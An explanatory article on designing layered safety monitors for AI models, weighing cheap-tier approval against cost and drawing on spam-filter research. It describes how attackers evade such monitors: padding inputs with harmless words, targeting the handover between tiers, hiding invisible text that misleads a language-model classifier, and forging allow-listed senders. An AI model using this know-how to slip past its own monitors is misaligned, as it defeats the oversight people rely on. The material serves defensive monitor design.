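# Which tier of a layered AI safety monitor should be able to approve inputs

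## What a tier can decide, and why cheap approval saves money

A safety monitor for an AI model is a program that reads the messages between the model and its users and tries to stop harmful ones, such as a request for help breaking into a hospital's network or a reply that gives that help. Companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) need monitors because a model that can help secure a network can also help attack it.

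The obvious monitor is a second language model that reads and judges everything. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, write that checking every step of an agent's work this way often adds too much cost and delay to be practical. The delay matters because a person or a program is usually waiting for the result. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, list safety screening among the jobs that small models do around a large one during that wait.

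Companies build monitors in layers, or tiers. Each tier is one check, and the checks run in order, usually from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest tier may be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations of the model it monitors (the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer). The most expensive may be a large language model or a person. A monitor is a cascade if each tier decides whether the next one gets the input. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run cascades of some kind.

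*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces this design to a face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones built in 2001. A typical photograph has about 50,000 windows that could contain a face, but at most a few dozen faces. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, by Viola and Jones, describes a very fast first filter that almost never missed a face but wrongly flagged half of the windows without one. The detector immediately discarded any window the filter labelled "non-face". It had 38 stages, and the average window went through fewer than two.

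Discarding an image window in face detection is like approving a harmless request without further checks, and it worked very well there. But the people in those photographs weren't trying to evade the detector, whereas people who want harmful help from an AI model do write their requests to get past the filter. That makes it much less obvious that a cheap tier should be able to give any input final approval.

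### The powers of a tier

A tier can do four things with an input. It can approve or block the input without further checks, escalate it to the next tier for a decision, or add to a score that a later rule will use to decide. Whether a tier can also subtract from the score matters, because padding (adding harmless-looking words or data to a harmful input) works by lowering it. One tier can have several of these powers. Google's probes for Gemini, for instance, approve inputs with low scores, block those with high scores and send those in between to a larger model.

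A cheap tier that only escalates suspicious inputs to a better judge also approves inputs in effect, even if the design document gives it no authority to do so. Any input it does not escalate goes on to the model or the user without any other check.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents, describes a monitor in which a fast classifier marks each tool call (a command that the agent sends to another program) as safe, warning or critical. In one version, a slower language model then judges both the warnings and the critical calls. In another, it judges only the critical calls, and warnings go through just as safe calls do. This change let no additional malicious calls through in the test, because the classifier had marked all of them as critical. It also cut the share of calls sent to the judge from 63.2% to 42.9%, and the average time per call from 764 to 520 milliseconds.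 However, it lets the fast classifier approve more calls, which adds risk if the classifier ever marks a malicious call as a warning.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss is a harmful input that the monitor approves, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it approves. A false alarm is a harmless input that a tier flags or blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags or blocks. Most classifiers produce a score instead of a verdict, so the operator picks a threshold, the score at which the tier changes its decision. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones.

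A miss rate therefore means little without the matching false alarm rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares several models under one limit, which is that each may flag at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, the guard model the paper is named after catches 78.6% of harmful requests, while a DeepSeek model catches only 46.6%. The two are almost equal on F1, a common measure that combines missed harm and wrong flags into one number (88.8% and 88.5%). The DeepSeek model does worse under the limit because reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves no good place to set a stricter threshold. Moving the threshold far enough to meet the limit makes the model miss many harmful requests. This comparison is the one to ask for when choosing a first tier, because a first tier can escalate only a limited number of inputs.

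Results are better for narrower tasks. Alfano and colleagues built a probe to detect cyber misuse and set it to flag at most 5% of harmless traces. It caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in their test, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor reduced the server's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. A cheaper monitor can therefore be the more accurate one, at least on the kind of material it was trained for. What follows assumes the more common case, in which the more expensive tier is more accurate.

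### A million exchanges

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The cheap tier costs 1 unit per exchange it checks, and the strong tier costs 100. At the threshold the company has chosen, the cheap tier escalates 5% of all exchanges and misses 5% of the harmful ones, which is a little better than the cyber probe's result. The strong tier misses 10% of the harmful exchanges it checks. All these figures are invented, and the table shows what they imply for different monitors.

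| Monitor | Exchanges the strong tier checks | Cost in units | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tier checks everything | 1,000,000 | 100 million | 10 |
| Cheap tier escalates 5% and approves the rest | 50,000 | 6 million | 14.5 |
| Cheap tier may block but not approve | almost 1,000,000 | about 101 million | 10 or fewer |
| Cheap tier escalates 5%, but attackers have raised its miss rate to 60% | 50,000 | 6 million | 64 |

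In the cascade, the cheap tier checks every exchange for 1 million units in total, and the strong tier checks 50,000 of them for another 5 million. The cheap tier approves 5 harmful exchanges, and the strong tier misses a tenth of the other 95, or 9.5 on average. Compared with having the strong tier check everything, the cascade cuts the company's bill by 94% and lets through 4.5 more harmful exchanges on average. Many companies would accept that trade, and it is a defensible one.

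If the cheap tier could only block and not approve, every exchange it did not block would have to go to the strong tier. Even if it blocked all 100 harmful exchanges, 999,900 would remain, and the total cost would be about 101 million, slightly more than with no cheap tier. Safety might improve, though. If the cheap tier could confidently block 50 of the harmful exchanges, the strong tier would miss a tenth of the other 50, and total misses would fall from 10 to 5.

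The result does not depend on these particular figures for the cheap tier. If that tier escalates a share e of the traffic, the cascade costs 1 + 100e units per exchange, against 100 for the strong tier alone. The cascade is cheaper only when e is below 99%, so the cheap tier must decide more than 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 exchanges, by itself. Only 100 exchanges are harmful, so at least 9,900 of those it decides are harmless, and it must either approve them or wrongly block them. When harm is rare, a cascade that saves money without wrongly blocking many harmless exchanges must therefore let some tier approve cheaply.

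The same sum fits the measurements in *SilentCall*. Its classifier takes 4 milliseconds per call. One version of the cascade escalates 63.2% of calls and averages 764 milliseconds per call, while the other escalates 42.9% and averages 520 milliseconds. Both results imply that the judge takes about 1.2 seconds per escalated call. Escalation accounts for almost all of the average time, so an operator who wants a faster monitor has an incentive to escalate less and approve more.

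Suppose attackers learn what the cheap tier lets through and raise its miss rate from 5% to 60%. It now approves 60 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and the strong tier misses 4 of the remaining 40, for 64 misses in all. Even a perfect strong tier would leave 60 misses, because it never receives those exchanges. The company's ordinary statistics would show nothing wrong, since the bill stays at 6 million and the escalation rate hardly changes when 55 of about 50,000 escalations disappear.

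In a longer 2004 paper on the face detector, Viola and Jones give the general rule that a cascade's detection rate is the product of its tiers' detection rates, each measured on the inputs that reach that tier. Here the product is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 before the attackers adapt and 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 afterwards. False alarm rates multiply too, which makes the design attractive. Ten stages that each catch 99% of faces and wrongly pass on 30% of non-faces will together catch about 90% of faces, with a false alarm rate of around six in a million. But the overall detection rate can't be higher than the lowest tier's, because later tiers can't catch an attack that an earlier tier has approved.

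Real guard models move the result around a good deal even with no attacker in sight. Put the 93.1% from the cyber probe in place of the invented 95%, and the cascade misses about 16 harmful exchanges. Put in the 78.6% that Iris Content Guard manages on harmful requests, and it misses about 29. (The match is loose, because the probe's figure counts chunks of an agent's work and not whole exchanges.)

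### When harm is rare, and when it is not

In the example, the base rate, or the share of exchanges that are harmful before any check, is 1 in 10,000. Base rates have unintuitive effects on how much we can infer from a flag or an approval. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates these effects for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms are still false. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that no one would care about the alarms at that point.

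Similarly, of the 50,000 exchanges the cheap tier flags in the worked example, 95 are harmful, or about 1 in 526. That is fine if the tier escalates them, because the strong tier sorts out the rest, but it would be terrible if the tier blocked them. At the same threshold, the company would turn away 49,905 harmless exchanges and still pay 96 million units, since the strong tier would have to check the other 950,000. A tier that can block therefore needs a far stricter threshold than one that escalates, which means it catches fewer harmful exchanges.

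Axelsson also noticed the reverse effect, which matters more for approval. When attacks are rare, "no alarm" is nearly always correct, however bad the detector is. Before the attackers adapt, about 99.9995% of the exchanges the cheap tier approves are harmless. After they have pushed its miss rate to 60%, the figure is still about 99.994%. If the tier approved everything without looking, it would be 99.99%. So the share of approvals that turn out to be harmless is almost useless for judging whether the tier works. The miss rate is the useful measure, but calculating it requires finding the harmful exchanges that got through.

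When most of the traffic is bad, a cheap tier can save much of the cost by blocking messages, without approving any. If 80% of a million messages are bad, as can happen with mail, and the cheap tier blocks three quarters of the bad ones, the strong tier has 600,000 fewer messages to check. This cuts the strong tier's load by 60% and the total cost from 100 million to 41 million units.

Real mail servers work at similar rates. RWTH Aachen's *Incoming Mail Summary* (2025) covers a German technical university's mail gateway for September of that year. The gateway classed 80.2% of messages as threats. It stopped 52.7% of all messages because of the sending server address's record and 24.7% because of the sending domain's record. Together, these two cheap checks removed about 77% of the load, more than in the invented case. An RWTH Aachen help page updated in May 2026 says the gateway can reject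 over 77.5% of messages based on the sending server's reputation. These percentages include any legitimate mail the gateway refused and leave out the bad mail it accepted, because it can only count what it stopped.

The measured share of email that is bad depends on where it is counted. M3AAWG (2014), an industry group of internet and email providers, found that between 87% and 90% of email was abusive from 2012 to mid-2014, counting each connection that a provider dropped as one message. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, puts spam at 44.99% of the world's email in 2025. At Kaspersky's rate, a tier that blocks three quarters of the bad mail would remove about 34% of the load, which is still a useful saving. Blocking can't remove more than the bad share of the traffic unless it also blocks honest users. That limit is between 45% and 90% for mail, and 0.01% for the AI company in the example.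 Most chatbot requests are harmless, so an AI company that wants to save as much as a mail gateway does has to let a tier approve inputs.

### The extra error of an early decision

There is an exact formula for what a cascade gives up. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, derive it for cascades in which a small language model answers a question and a decision module either returns that answer or passes the question to a stronger model. They compare the cascade with the strongest model working alone:

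extra error = the sum, over the early tiers, of (share of inputs that the tier decides) × (the tier's error rate on those inputs − the strongest model's error rate on the same inputs)

Inputs that reach the strongest model get the same answer whether we use the layered monitor or that model alone, so they don't affect the difference in performance. The difference comes only from inputs that an earlier tier settled, and it depends on how much better the strongest model would have done on each group of them.

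We can check this on the example cascade by counting misses among the 100 harmful exchanges. The cheap tier decides only the 5% that it approves, and its error rate on those is 100%, because every harmful exchange it approves is a miss. The strong tier would have missed 10% of the same exchanges. The extra error is therefore 5% × (100% − 10%) = 4.5%, or 4.5 exchanges in 100, which matches the difference between the cascade's 14.5 misses and the 10 misses of the strong tier alone.

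That 10% is correct only if the harmful exchanges that the cheap tier misses are no harder for the strong tier than any others. The cascade adds no misses if the strong tier would also have missed all five of the exchanges that the cheap tier missed, and it adds five if the strong tier would have caught them all. A company can check this by running the strong tier on harmful exchanges that the cheap tier approved. A high miss rate for the cheap tier is less alarming if the strong tier misses the same exchanges.

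Sun and colleagues conclude that a cascade makes more errors than its strongest model, provided that the strongest model is at least as accurate as the early tiers on the inputs they decide, and more accurate on at least one group of those inputs. They call this condition mild, but a safety monitor may not meet it if false alarms count as errors. Suppose the strong tier wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic. On the 950,000 exchanges that the cheap tier approves, the strong tier would have raised about 9,500 false alarms while catching 4 or 5 harmful exchanges. The cheap tier is then much more accurate than the strong tier on those exchanges, and the cascade makes fewer errors than the strong tier alone.

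For misses, the condition always holds when the cheap tier can only approve or escalate, because the cheap tier is wrong on every harmful input it approves and the strong tier cannot do worse than that. Early blocking reduces misses. If the cheap tier blocks half of the harmful inputs, it misses none of that half, whereas the strong tier would have missed 10% of it. The formula then gives 50% × (0% − 10%) = −5%, which corresponds to the 5 misses that the block-only monitor avoided. Any extra misses in a monitor therefore come from approval.

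The gap exists even without an attacker, and Sun and colleagues show that attackers can widen it with crafted inputs. When the cheap tier's miss rate is 60%, the formula gives 60% × 90% = 54%, or 54 extra misses per 100 harmful inputs (64 instead of 10).

### Why sound tiers can make an unsound cascade

Making every tier robust, so that small changes to an input cannot flip its verdict, is not enough to fix this. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for image classifiers that can issue a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a certain small distance of the input. The cascade runs these classifiers in a fixed order and returns the label of the first one that can certify its answer, or the last one's label if none can. A certificate from one classifier may not hold for the cascade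 as a whole, although people had assumed it did.

A cascade's certificate can fail even when each classifier's own certificate is true. Suppose the early classifier favors the label "3" for an image of a handwritten digit but cannot certify it. The later classifier labels the image "8" and can certify that, so the cascade returns "8" with a certificate. Now suppose a few pixels change, well within the certified distance. The early classifier can certify "3" for the new image, so the cascade returns "3" without running the later classifier. The later classifier would still have labeled the image "8", as its certificate guaranteed, but neither classifier's certificate covers which of them determines the cascade's output.

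Mangal and colleagues then searched for such images in cascades of two to seven classifiers that an earlier group had published. In the worst case, a cascade for handwritten digits was correct and supposedly certified on 96.3% of the test images, but held up on only 11.2% after the search. The best single classifier in that cascade, used alone, had valid certificates for 95.5%. On small colour photographs, the search broke between 3% and 18% of the certificates. These percentages do not carry over to monitors for language models, because they come from image classifiers from 2018 and the distance between two images is much easier to measure than the distance between two requests. The reasoning does carry over. A company that has tested each tier separately and found it hard to fool has not yet tested its cascade, because an attacker can also target the handover between tiers.

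Mangal and colleagues offer a way to combine classifiers by vote that keeps the guarantee. The group certifies its answer only if the certified votes for the winner outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. But every classifier must run on every input, which gives up the savings of a cascade. A monitor in which any tier may block and only the last may approve would also keep the guarantee for harmful inputs, where it matters most. If one tier provably flags a harmful input and everything close to it, no other tier can overrule that. This is the block-only monitor from the worked example, which takes 101 million units instead of 6 million.

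## Email filters: harmless words and allowed senders

Reputation checks at RWTH Aachen's gateway stop about 77% of incoming mail. A later check decides what happens to the rest, and once it sends a message to the inbox, nobody examines that message again until the recipient opens it. Mail filters have long made this decision in two ways that take little computation. They score the words in the message, or they accept it if the sender is on a list. Senders of spam and phishing (mail that tricks the reader into giving up a password or money) have attacked both methods for more than twenty years, so the ways each one fails are well documented.

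### How a filter adds up words

A statistical spam filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and classifies the message as spam if the sum is above a threshold.

A naive Bayes filter finds the weights by counting:

weight of a word = log (share of spam that contains it ÷ share of legitimate mail that contains it)

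If "refinance" appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, the ratio is 20 and the weight, its natural logarithm, is about 3.0. A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail gets about −0.7. The filter also adds a constant for how common spam is overall. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, which would be the right way to combine the evidence if words appeared independently of one another. The method is called "naive" because it assumes they do, although words like "password" and "account" often appear together.

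A maximum entropy filter, better known today as logistic regression, adds weights in the same way but learns them differently. Training adjusts all the weights together until their sums separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and a spam message contains two telltale words, with weights of +1.0 and +1.5. The sum is 2.5, so the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds two harmless words that weigh −1.0 each. The sum drops to 0.5, so the filter delivers the message, even though it still contains the telltale words and the spammer's link.

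Adding harmless words to a spam email is the simplest form of padding. It works because harmless words lower the email's spam score, so the sender can add enough of them to offset any fixed number of suspicious words.

### What padding did to two Hotmail filters

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter. They trained one filter of each type on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of that May. They set both thresholds so that 10% of legitimate mail counted as spam. No mail provider would accept that many false alarms, though Lowd and Meek attributed some of them to users who had labelled their mail wrongly. The high rate doesn't exaggerate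 how well the attack works. When they briefly tried a limit of 5%, the filters were easier to fool, as one would expect, since with a higher threshold the spammer doesn't have to lower a message's score as much.

The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam delivered.

| What the attacker can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, with no feedback from the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
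| Send roughly 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send roughly 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

An attacker who gets no feedback from the filter can get spam past it with 150 added words, and one who can test it needs only 30. The figures without feedback assume a good guess about which words the filter treats as signs of legitimate email. A list based on Reuters news stories worked best against naive Bayes, but it would have taken 735 words against the maximum entropy filter. A list based on Usenet discussions needed 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, so a spammer who didn't know which filter was in use could still have got past either one with fewer than 300.

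Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, because most mail was already spam by then and a lot of it contained random words. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reports a similar result from his earlier test, in which only 0.04% of the spam he padded with random words got through. Very common English words worked better in Lowd and Meek's test, but it generally took around a thousand or more of them.

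The most important result for choosing a first tier is that the more accurate filter was easier to fool. At the same false alarm rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so anyone comparing the two on ordinary mail would have picked it. But it also had larger negative weights. Its most harmless-looking word provided 63% of the score change needed to get the median blocked spam delivered, compared with 13% for the strongest word in the naive Bayes filter. A filter trained for accuracy will rely on any strong sign that a message is legitimate, which is sensible until spammers learn to add that sign themselves. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

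The word counts in the table come from average weights. Lowd and Meek also padded actual messages, adding up to 100 words to each, one at a time. With words from the smaller search, the naive Bayes filter blocked 62.5% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.8% less. The worked example above, in which attackers raise a cheap tier's miss rate to 60%, assumes a milder effect.

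A spammer can get that kind of feedback from a webmail service, because anyone can open an account and send mail to it. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many accounts the filter protects. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 test messages are reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages delivered, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming quotes a 2002 argument by the programmer Paul Graham that the most harmless words are different for every recipient (the names of friends, the jargon of a job) and that spammers can't find out what they are. That is a good defence of a filter trained on one person's mail, but it doesn't apply to a filter that serves all of Hotmail, and a company's AI monitor is much more like the Hotmail filter.

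Graham-Cumming concludes that padding attacks are real but either impractical or possible to defeat, mainly by denying spammers feedback. In his own successful attack, he sent one user 10,000 messages, each with a remote image that reported back when the message was opened. A mail program that doesn't load remote images blocks that feedback. By Lowd and Meek's figures, cutting off feedback raises the number of words needed to beat the maximum entropy filter from 9 to 149, which makes it worth doing, but a spammer can still easily add 149 words.

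### Retraining, and who reports the misses

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Once spammers overuse a harmless word, it starts to appear in the spam examples and stops counting as harmless. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked it at a rate within 1.4% of their earlier rate for unpadded spam.

This test favored the defender because the padding in the training and test messages came from the same lists. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) make this objection in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* and show how strong the effect is. When they added ten padding words to half of the training spam, an ordinary logistic regression filter caught about a third more spam under their heaviest attack. With thirty or more, padding a message made it easier to catch. But the training and test padding again came from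 one list, and spammers can change lists. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining also depends on somebody noticing the misses. People who get spam are annoyed by it and can report it by pressing a button. An AI company can't rely on its users in the same way, because a user who wanted help with a cyberattack and got it isn't going to report the monitor's mistake.

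Retraining also gives attackers a new target. Graham-Cumming flooded a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts with 341,700 junk messages, each containing one made-up word. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.8% to under 97%, which let through only 101 extra messages. A 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, which Graham-Cumming summarises, is more worrying. They put common English words into the spam that a filter trained on, and the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The filter had learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it wrongly flagged more legitimate messages that used them.

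Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, but they are skeptical of this. An attacker can average out the noise by sending more test messages, while honest users have to live with the deliberate errors.

### Scoring a message in pieces

Jorgensen and colleagues' filter splits a message into segments and scores each one separately. If any segment looks like spam, the filter classifies the whole message as spam.

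If the two telltale words in the invented message land in one segment and the padding in another, the first segment scores 2.5 and the second −2.0. The filter blocks the message because the first score is above the threshold. The spammer can add a thousand more harmless words to the second segment without changing the score of the first.

The actual filter works with probabilities:

P(message is legitimate) = P(segment 1 is harmless) × P(segment 2 is harmless) × …

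None of these factors can be greater than 1. If the segment with the sales pitch has a 10% chance of being harmless, the whole message has at most a 10% chance of being legitimate, whatever else is in it. Adding a segment of padding that is 99% certain to be harmless lowers that to 9.9%.

Any segment can therefore get a message blocked but not approved. The compute-heavy block-only monitor has the same restriction, but here the rule applies inside a single filter, which reads the same words as before, adds them up in separate groups, and takes almost no compute to run.

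Splitting a message only helps if the padding ends up in a different segment from the spam. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting, the simplest of which was to cut each message in half. The best method sorted the words into three groups by whether they were typical of spam, legitimate mail or neither, so their position in the message made no difference.

The test used 36,674 messages from a public collection, divided by date into eleven batches. Each filter was trained on one batch and then classified the next. Half of the spam had up to 500 harmless words added to it, and the thresholds were set so that 90% of the flagged messages were spam.

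| Filter | Spam caught without padding | Spam caught after adding 500 words to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Any-segment rule, message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Any-segment rule, words sorted by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Because half of the spam had no padding, these averages make the attack look weaker than it was. If the filters did as well as before on the unpadded half, then logistic regression caught only about 15% of the padded messages, compared with about 37% for cutting the message in half and 89% for sorting the words. These figures are rough because the thresholds moved a little to keep the 90% fixed. The attack got most of the padded spam past logistic regression even though only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used.

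Cutting the message in half fails because the attacker controls where the cut falls and can add enough padding to reach into both halves. When Jorgensen and colleagues spread the padding through the message instead of putting it at the end, the share of spam caught fell further, to 50.6%.

Sorting the words by type is much harder to get around, but an attacker who knows enough can still weaken the filter. In an extreme test, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed that the spammer had seen all of the training messages and knew which words the filter used, and they added every useful harmless word to every spam message. The sorting filter then caught 74.3% of spam, and only 77% of what it flagged was spam. Logistic regression caught 5.7%. They considered all of the filters beaten at that point, which seems slightly too harsh a judgment of the sorting filter.

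They also tested a filter that ignored harmless words and scored only spam-like ones. Padding had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 75.7% of spam, even with nobody attacking it. Words typical of legitimate mail therefore carry a lot of information, and a filter that ignores them misses about a fifth of the spam it would otherwise catch, in exchange for protection against occasional attacks. One-way malware classifiers, whose scores cannot fall when an attacker adds something, involve the same tradeoff.

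The any-segment rule also raises more false alarms as messages get longer, because each segment is another chance for one. The effect is small with two or three segments. But if a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless messages that have 20 segments. The operator can raise the threshold for each segment, but then the filter starts to miss short pieces of spam. The same problem arises for Google's probes, which have to find harmful requests inside very long prompts.

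### Padding in 2025 and 2026

Spammers often use an email's styling code to hide their padding from the reader. The recipient sees a short message about a gift card, while a filter that reads the email's source also processes a few hundred words about something else.

Barracuda, which sells email security, reports in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) that attackers sent more than a million phishing emails containing hidden text between April and mid-July. It describes hidden text as an old trick against word-scoring filters that attackers now also use against AI-based ones. The hidden text included stories, chat and project notes. Harmless words like "puppy", "rhythm" and "book" were meant to offset suspicious ones like "rewards", "expires" and "card". In one example, a 20-word lure sits inside a 400-word invisible story.

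Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of harmless words into plausible sentences. According to Barracuda, AI now does this for free, and every email in a campaign can have different text. This makes retraining less effective, because it relies on spammers using the same words too often.

It is less clear how well hidden padding works. Barracuda's million includes only attacks that it detected, so it doesn't show how many reached an inbox elsewhere. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* quotes a researcher, Wescott, who had seen a few dozen cases in a single week. He said, "We did not see it work", but thought that it could.

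Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which draws on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, has more direct evidence. Talos, Cisco's security research group, gave the full source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and asked about the message's intent. The model answered "neutral", but after Talos added a little invisible text, it answered "positive". In a similar test, hidden text changed the answer from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". These are two chosen examples with a model that is now old, and they don't show how often the trick succeeds. They do show that replacing the word weights with a language model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because a model that can't distinguish visible from hidden text will take the padding into account, just as the old filters did.

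Talos also found an English phishing email with hidden French words, which misled the part of Microsoft's system that identifies a message's language. Some filters use the language to decide how to examine the rest of the message, so an attacker who fools that step may avoid the check that would have caught the email.

Talos recommends removing invisible text before anything scores the message, and Barracuda likewise advises judging the text that the recipient will see. Attackers have anticipated this to some extent by hiding the same text in several ways at once, in case a filter undoes one of them. Removing invisible text is still a good fix, because spammers then have to show their padding to readers, and fewer readers will fall for the scam. It doesn't change the additive scoring, so visible padding still works as well as before against the filter.

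A filter could also treat hidden text as suspicious. Talos found it far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. But ordinary newsletters also hide content, such as tracking images or a second layout for small screens, so it is better for hidden text to raise a message's spam score than to block the message outright.

### Approving by sender

An allow list lets the filter save itself the trouble of weighing words. SpamAssassin, a widely used free mail filter, is a convenient example because its rules are public. It runs many small tests on each message, and each test adds or subtracts points. By default, a total of 5 makes the message spam. (The manual advises against deleting anything automatically below 15, in line with the rule that blocking needs a stricter threshold than flagging.)

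If the sender's address is on the plain allow list, SpamAssassin subtracts 100 points from the message's spam score. This offsets evidence of spam just as a harmless word does, but by far more. The other tests would have to add 105 points for the message to be marked as spam, and in practice they won't.

The administrator can also make a test "short-circuit", so that a single hit skips all the remaining tests. The SpamAssassin documentation gives default scores of −100 for approving a message this way and +100 for blocking it. Another option, off by default, stops testing as soon as the running total falls below a chosen score. The order of the tests then matters, because a message that collects enough negative points early skips any later tests that would have added positive ones.

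All of this exists to save computing. In a note in an older version of SpamAssassin's *Shortcircuiting Ruleset*, a page of sample rules, the developer Justin Mason reports that his own server spent 20% less time scanning. That is well below the 94% in the worked example, and it includes time saved by early blocking as well as early approval. An older set of SpamAssassin stock rules approved mail from allow-listed senders early by default if the plugin was active. Later rules still check the allow lists first but leave it to the administrator whether to short-circuit.

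A plain allow list is weak because a sender can type anything in the "From" line of an email. The SpamAssassin manual recommends against using the list because it "blindly trusts the message". Administrators often use it to approve everyone at their own organisation, which is about the easiest entry for an outsider to guess. According to SpamAssassin's *I want to whitelist everyone at my site*, spammers who forge such an address have "whitelisted themselves", and they do so frequently because approving one's own organisation is such a common mistake. Forging the address is easier than padding a message with harmless words, since it requires no test messages or word list.

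The order of the sample rules makes the problem worse. In the current SpamAssassin version, the plain allow list, which is the easiest to abuse, comes first, followed by a virus scan and then the lists that verify the sender. A message with a forged address on the plain list therefore skips the virus scan, while one from a verified sender has to pass it. A server may well scan for viruses elsewhere, but the order is odd for an official sample.

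To guard against forged senders, SpamAssassin can check SPF, a public record of which servers may send mail for a domain, or DKIM, a cryptographic signature that the domain adds to its mail. Either one makes it much harder to impersonate another sender, but neither checks whether the message is harmless. The older sample rules approved every verified address at Gmail, where anybody can open an account within minutes (the current version uses a made-up domain). The phishing emails that Barracuda found in 2026 came from hacked websites or from lookalike domains on which the attackers had set up DKIM correctly. Malware with a valid signature poses the same problem for antivirus programs.

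SpamAssassin also ships with a default allow list. In a comment in the rules, the maintainers say it helps if the listed addresses belong to big companies "with lots of lawyers", because anyone who impersonates them will get into serious trouble. They also ask people not to add unmoderated mailing lists, since spammers could post to them. Spammers often target the entries on the default list, so these entries earn a smaller bonus than those an administrator adds. The approval therefore depends partly on the threat of legal action, which is outside the filter and deters spammers only to the extent that they are likely to be caught.

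### Microsoft 365 overrules its customers

Microsoft, which runs email for many organisations through Microsoft 365, has limited its customers' power to allow messages that its filter would block. According to Microsoft's account in *Mastering Configuration in Defender for Office 365* (Saini, 2021), customers had built up years of rules that delivered certain mail even after the system had found it malicious. Microsoft was already ignoring those rules for malware. In December 2020 it began ignoring them for "high confidence phishing" too, meaning messages that its filter is especially sure are phishing.

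Microsoft's current documentation, *Secure by default*, lists the settings that no longer let these two kinds of mail through: allowed senders and domains, users' Safe Senders in Outlook, the list of allowed server addresses, and administrators' mail flow rules. The messages go to quarantine, which customers can't switch off, and by default only an administrator can release them. The lists still work for ordinary spam.

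Microsoft gives three reasons for overruling a customer's lists of allowed senders and domains when it is highly confident that a message is phishing. Its data showed that the lists were too broad and were "causing more harm than good". High-confidence phishing verdicts are rarely false alarms, so overruling the customer seldom blocks good mail. Users are also 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine.

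The last of these figures is the most striking. It is a good argument for putting phishing in quarantine instead of the junk folder, but it has no bearing on whether an allow list should count. The other two reasons do, but Microsoft gives no figures for them. Saini does say that mail flow rules accounted for about 60% of the overrides of high-confidence phishing verdicts, which shows where the problem was but not how large it was. Check Point's *Override Microsoft’s High Confidence False Positive Phishing* disputes the claim about false alarms. It reports that customers find many messages with this verdict aren't phishing, and that administrators spend a lot of time reviewing them. Check Point sells a filter that checks mail after Microsoft has, so both companies have a commercial interest in this dispute.

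The change makes sense even without those figures, because it separates two jobs that an allow list used to do at once, which were skipping the filter's check and correcting the filter's mistakes about trusted senders. Under Microsoft's rule, the filter has to examine mail from listed senders too, because its verdict determines whether the list counts. The list can still let through a newsletter that the filter mistook for spam, but it can't overturn the filter's highest-confidence verdicts. Any company that wants to keep an allow list in front of an AI monitor could copy this rule, but it would have to run the check on every input.

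Some customers had good reasons for wanting malicious mail delivered. Companies send their own staff fake phishing emails to train them, and security teams keep mailboxes where employees can forward suspicious messages. Both had relied on mail flow rules, so Microsoft built a separate setting for them before it stopped those rules from letting such mail through. However, if an organisation's mail goes through another company's filter before it reaches Microsoft, the old allow lists can still deliver high-confidence phishing.

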